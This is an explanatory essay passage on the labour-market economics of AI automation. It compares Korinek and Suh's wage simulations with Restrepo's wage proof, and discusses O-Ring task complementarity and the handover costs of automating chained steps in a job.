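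Wages can collapse before machines do every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines start out doing 61% of tasks, and the economy has 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If the capital stock stayed the same, labour would lose its advantage over capital when machines could do 82% of tasks. In a scenario where full automation arrives after five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long series of harder tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

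These predictions are compatible with Restrepo's proof that total wages are never lower than they were before AI, because the two models have the same end point but different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, in which people's skills are the only input. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Korinek and Suh's workers start with a lot of capital that can't do their tasks, which makes labour scarce and wages high. In their model too, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation.

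The human brain is the best argument that the ranking of tasks by difficulty has an upper limit. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If a machine needed the same amount, an hour of any human work would cost between about $170 and $17,000 on H100s running at 12% of their peak speed, which is still too expensive for most jobs today. This comparison covers only the compute needed to do a task, not to learn it. Korinek and Suh define difficulty by the compute needed to do a task, but they use the growth of training compute to illustrate how fast the frontier moves.

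Scaling data could help measure how quickly AI automates the remaining tasks. Effective training compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year. If the automation frontier advances at the same rate, wages in Korinek and Suh's simulation keep growing only if each tenfold increase in compute automates less than about 16% of the tasks that people still do. Nobody has measured that percentage. Researchers could estimate it by giving successive models a fixed set of complete jobs and recording which tasks still needed a person.

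A society can also permanently reserve some tasks for humans by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call jobs that people might reserve this way, such as those of judges and priests, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. In their scenario with full automation after 20 years, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

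Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When minerals or other fixed resources account for 10% of output, wages in the simulation peak after about ten years, even though humans always have tasks left to do. Restrepo's proof about total wages assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

### Tasks within a single job

The models above let a firm decide separately whether a person or a machine does each task, but the tasks in a real job affect each other. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb assume that a product's quality equals the quality of each of its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the product even if the others are done well.

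Suppose a worker divides the day equally between two tasks and achieves a quality of 0.5 on each. The product's quality is the two task qualities multiplied together, or 0.25. A machine then takes over the first task at a quality of 0.4, and the worker, now spending the whole day on the second, achieves a quality of 1. The product's quality rises to 0.4, although the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. If a second machine with a quality of 0.4 took over the other task, the product's quality would fall to 0.16. The first machine has made the worker's remaining task more valuable and harder to automate profitably. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under this kind of partial automation, and that firms sometimes have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable.

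The order of steps in a job also affects which ones are worth automating. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to do neighbouring steps, and that firms use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. One likely reason is that every handover between a person and a machine takes time. If a person spends ten minutes checking the work at each handover, three AI steps in a row need ten minutes of checking, while three separate ones need thirty. Adding up the cost of automating each O\*NET task leaves out this handover time. The last human step in the middle of a chain may be worth automating even at a high price, because automating it also removes the handovers on either side.
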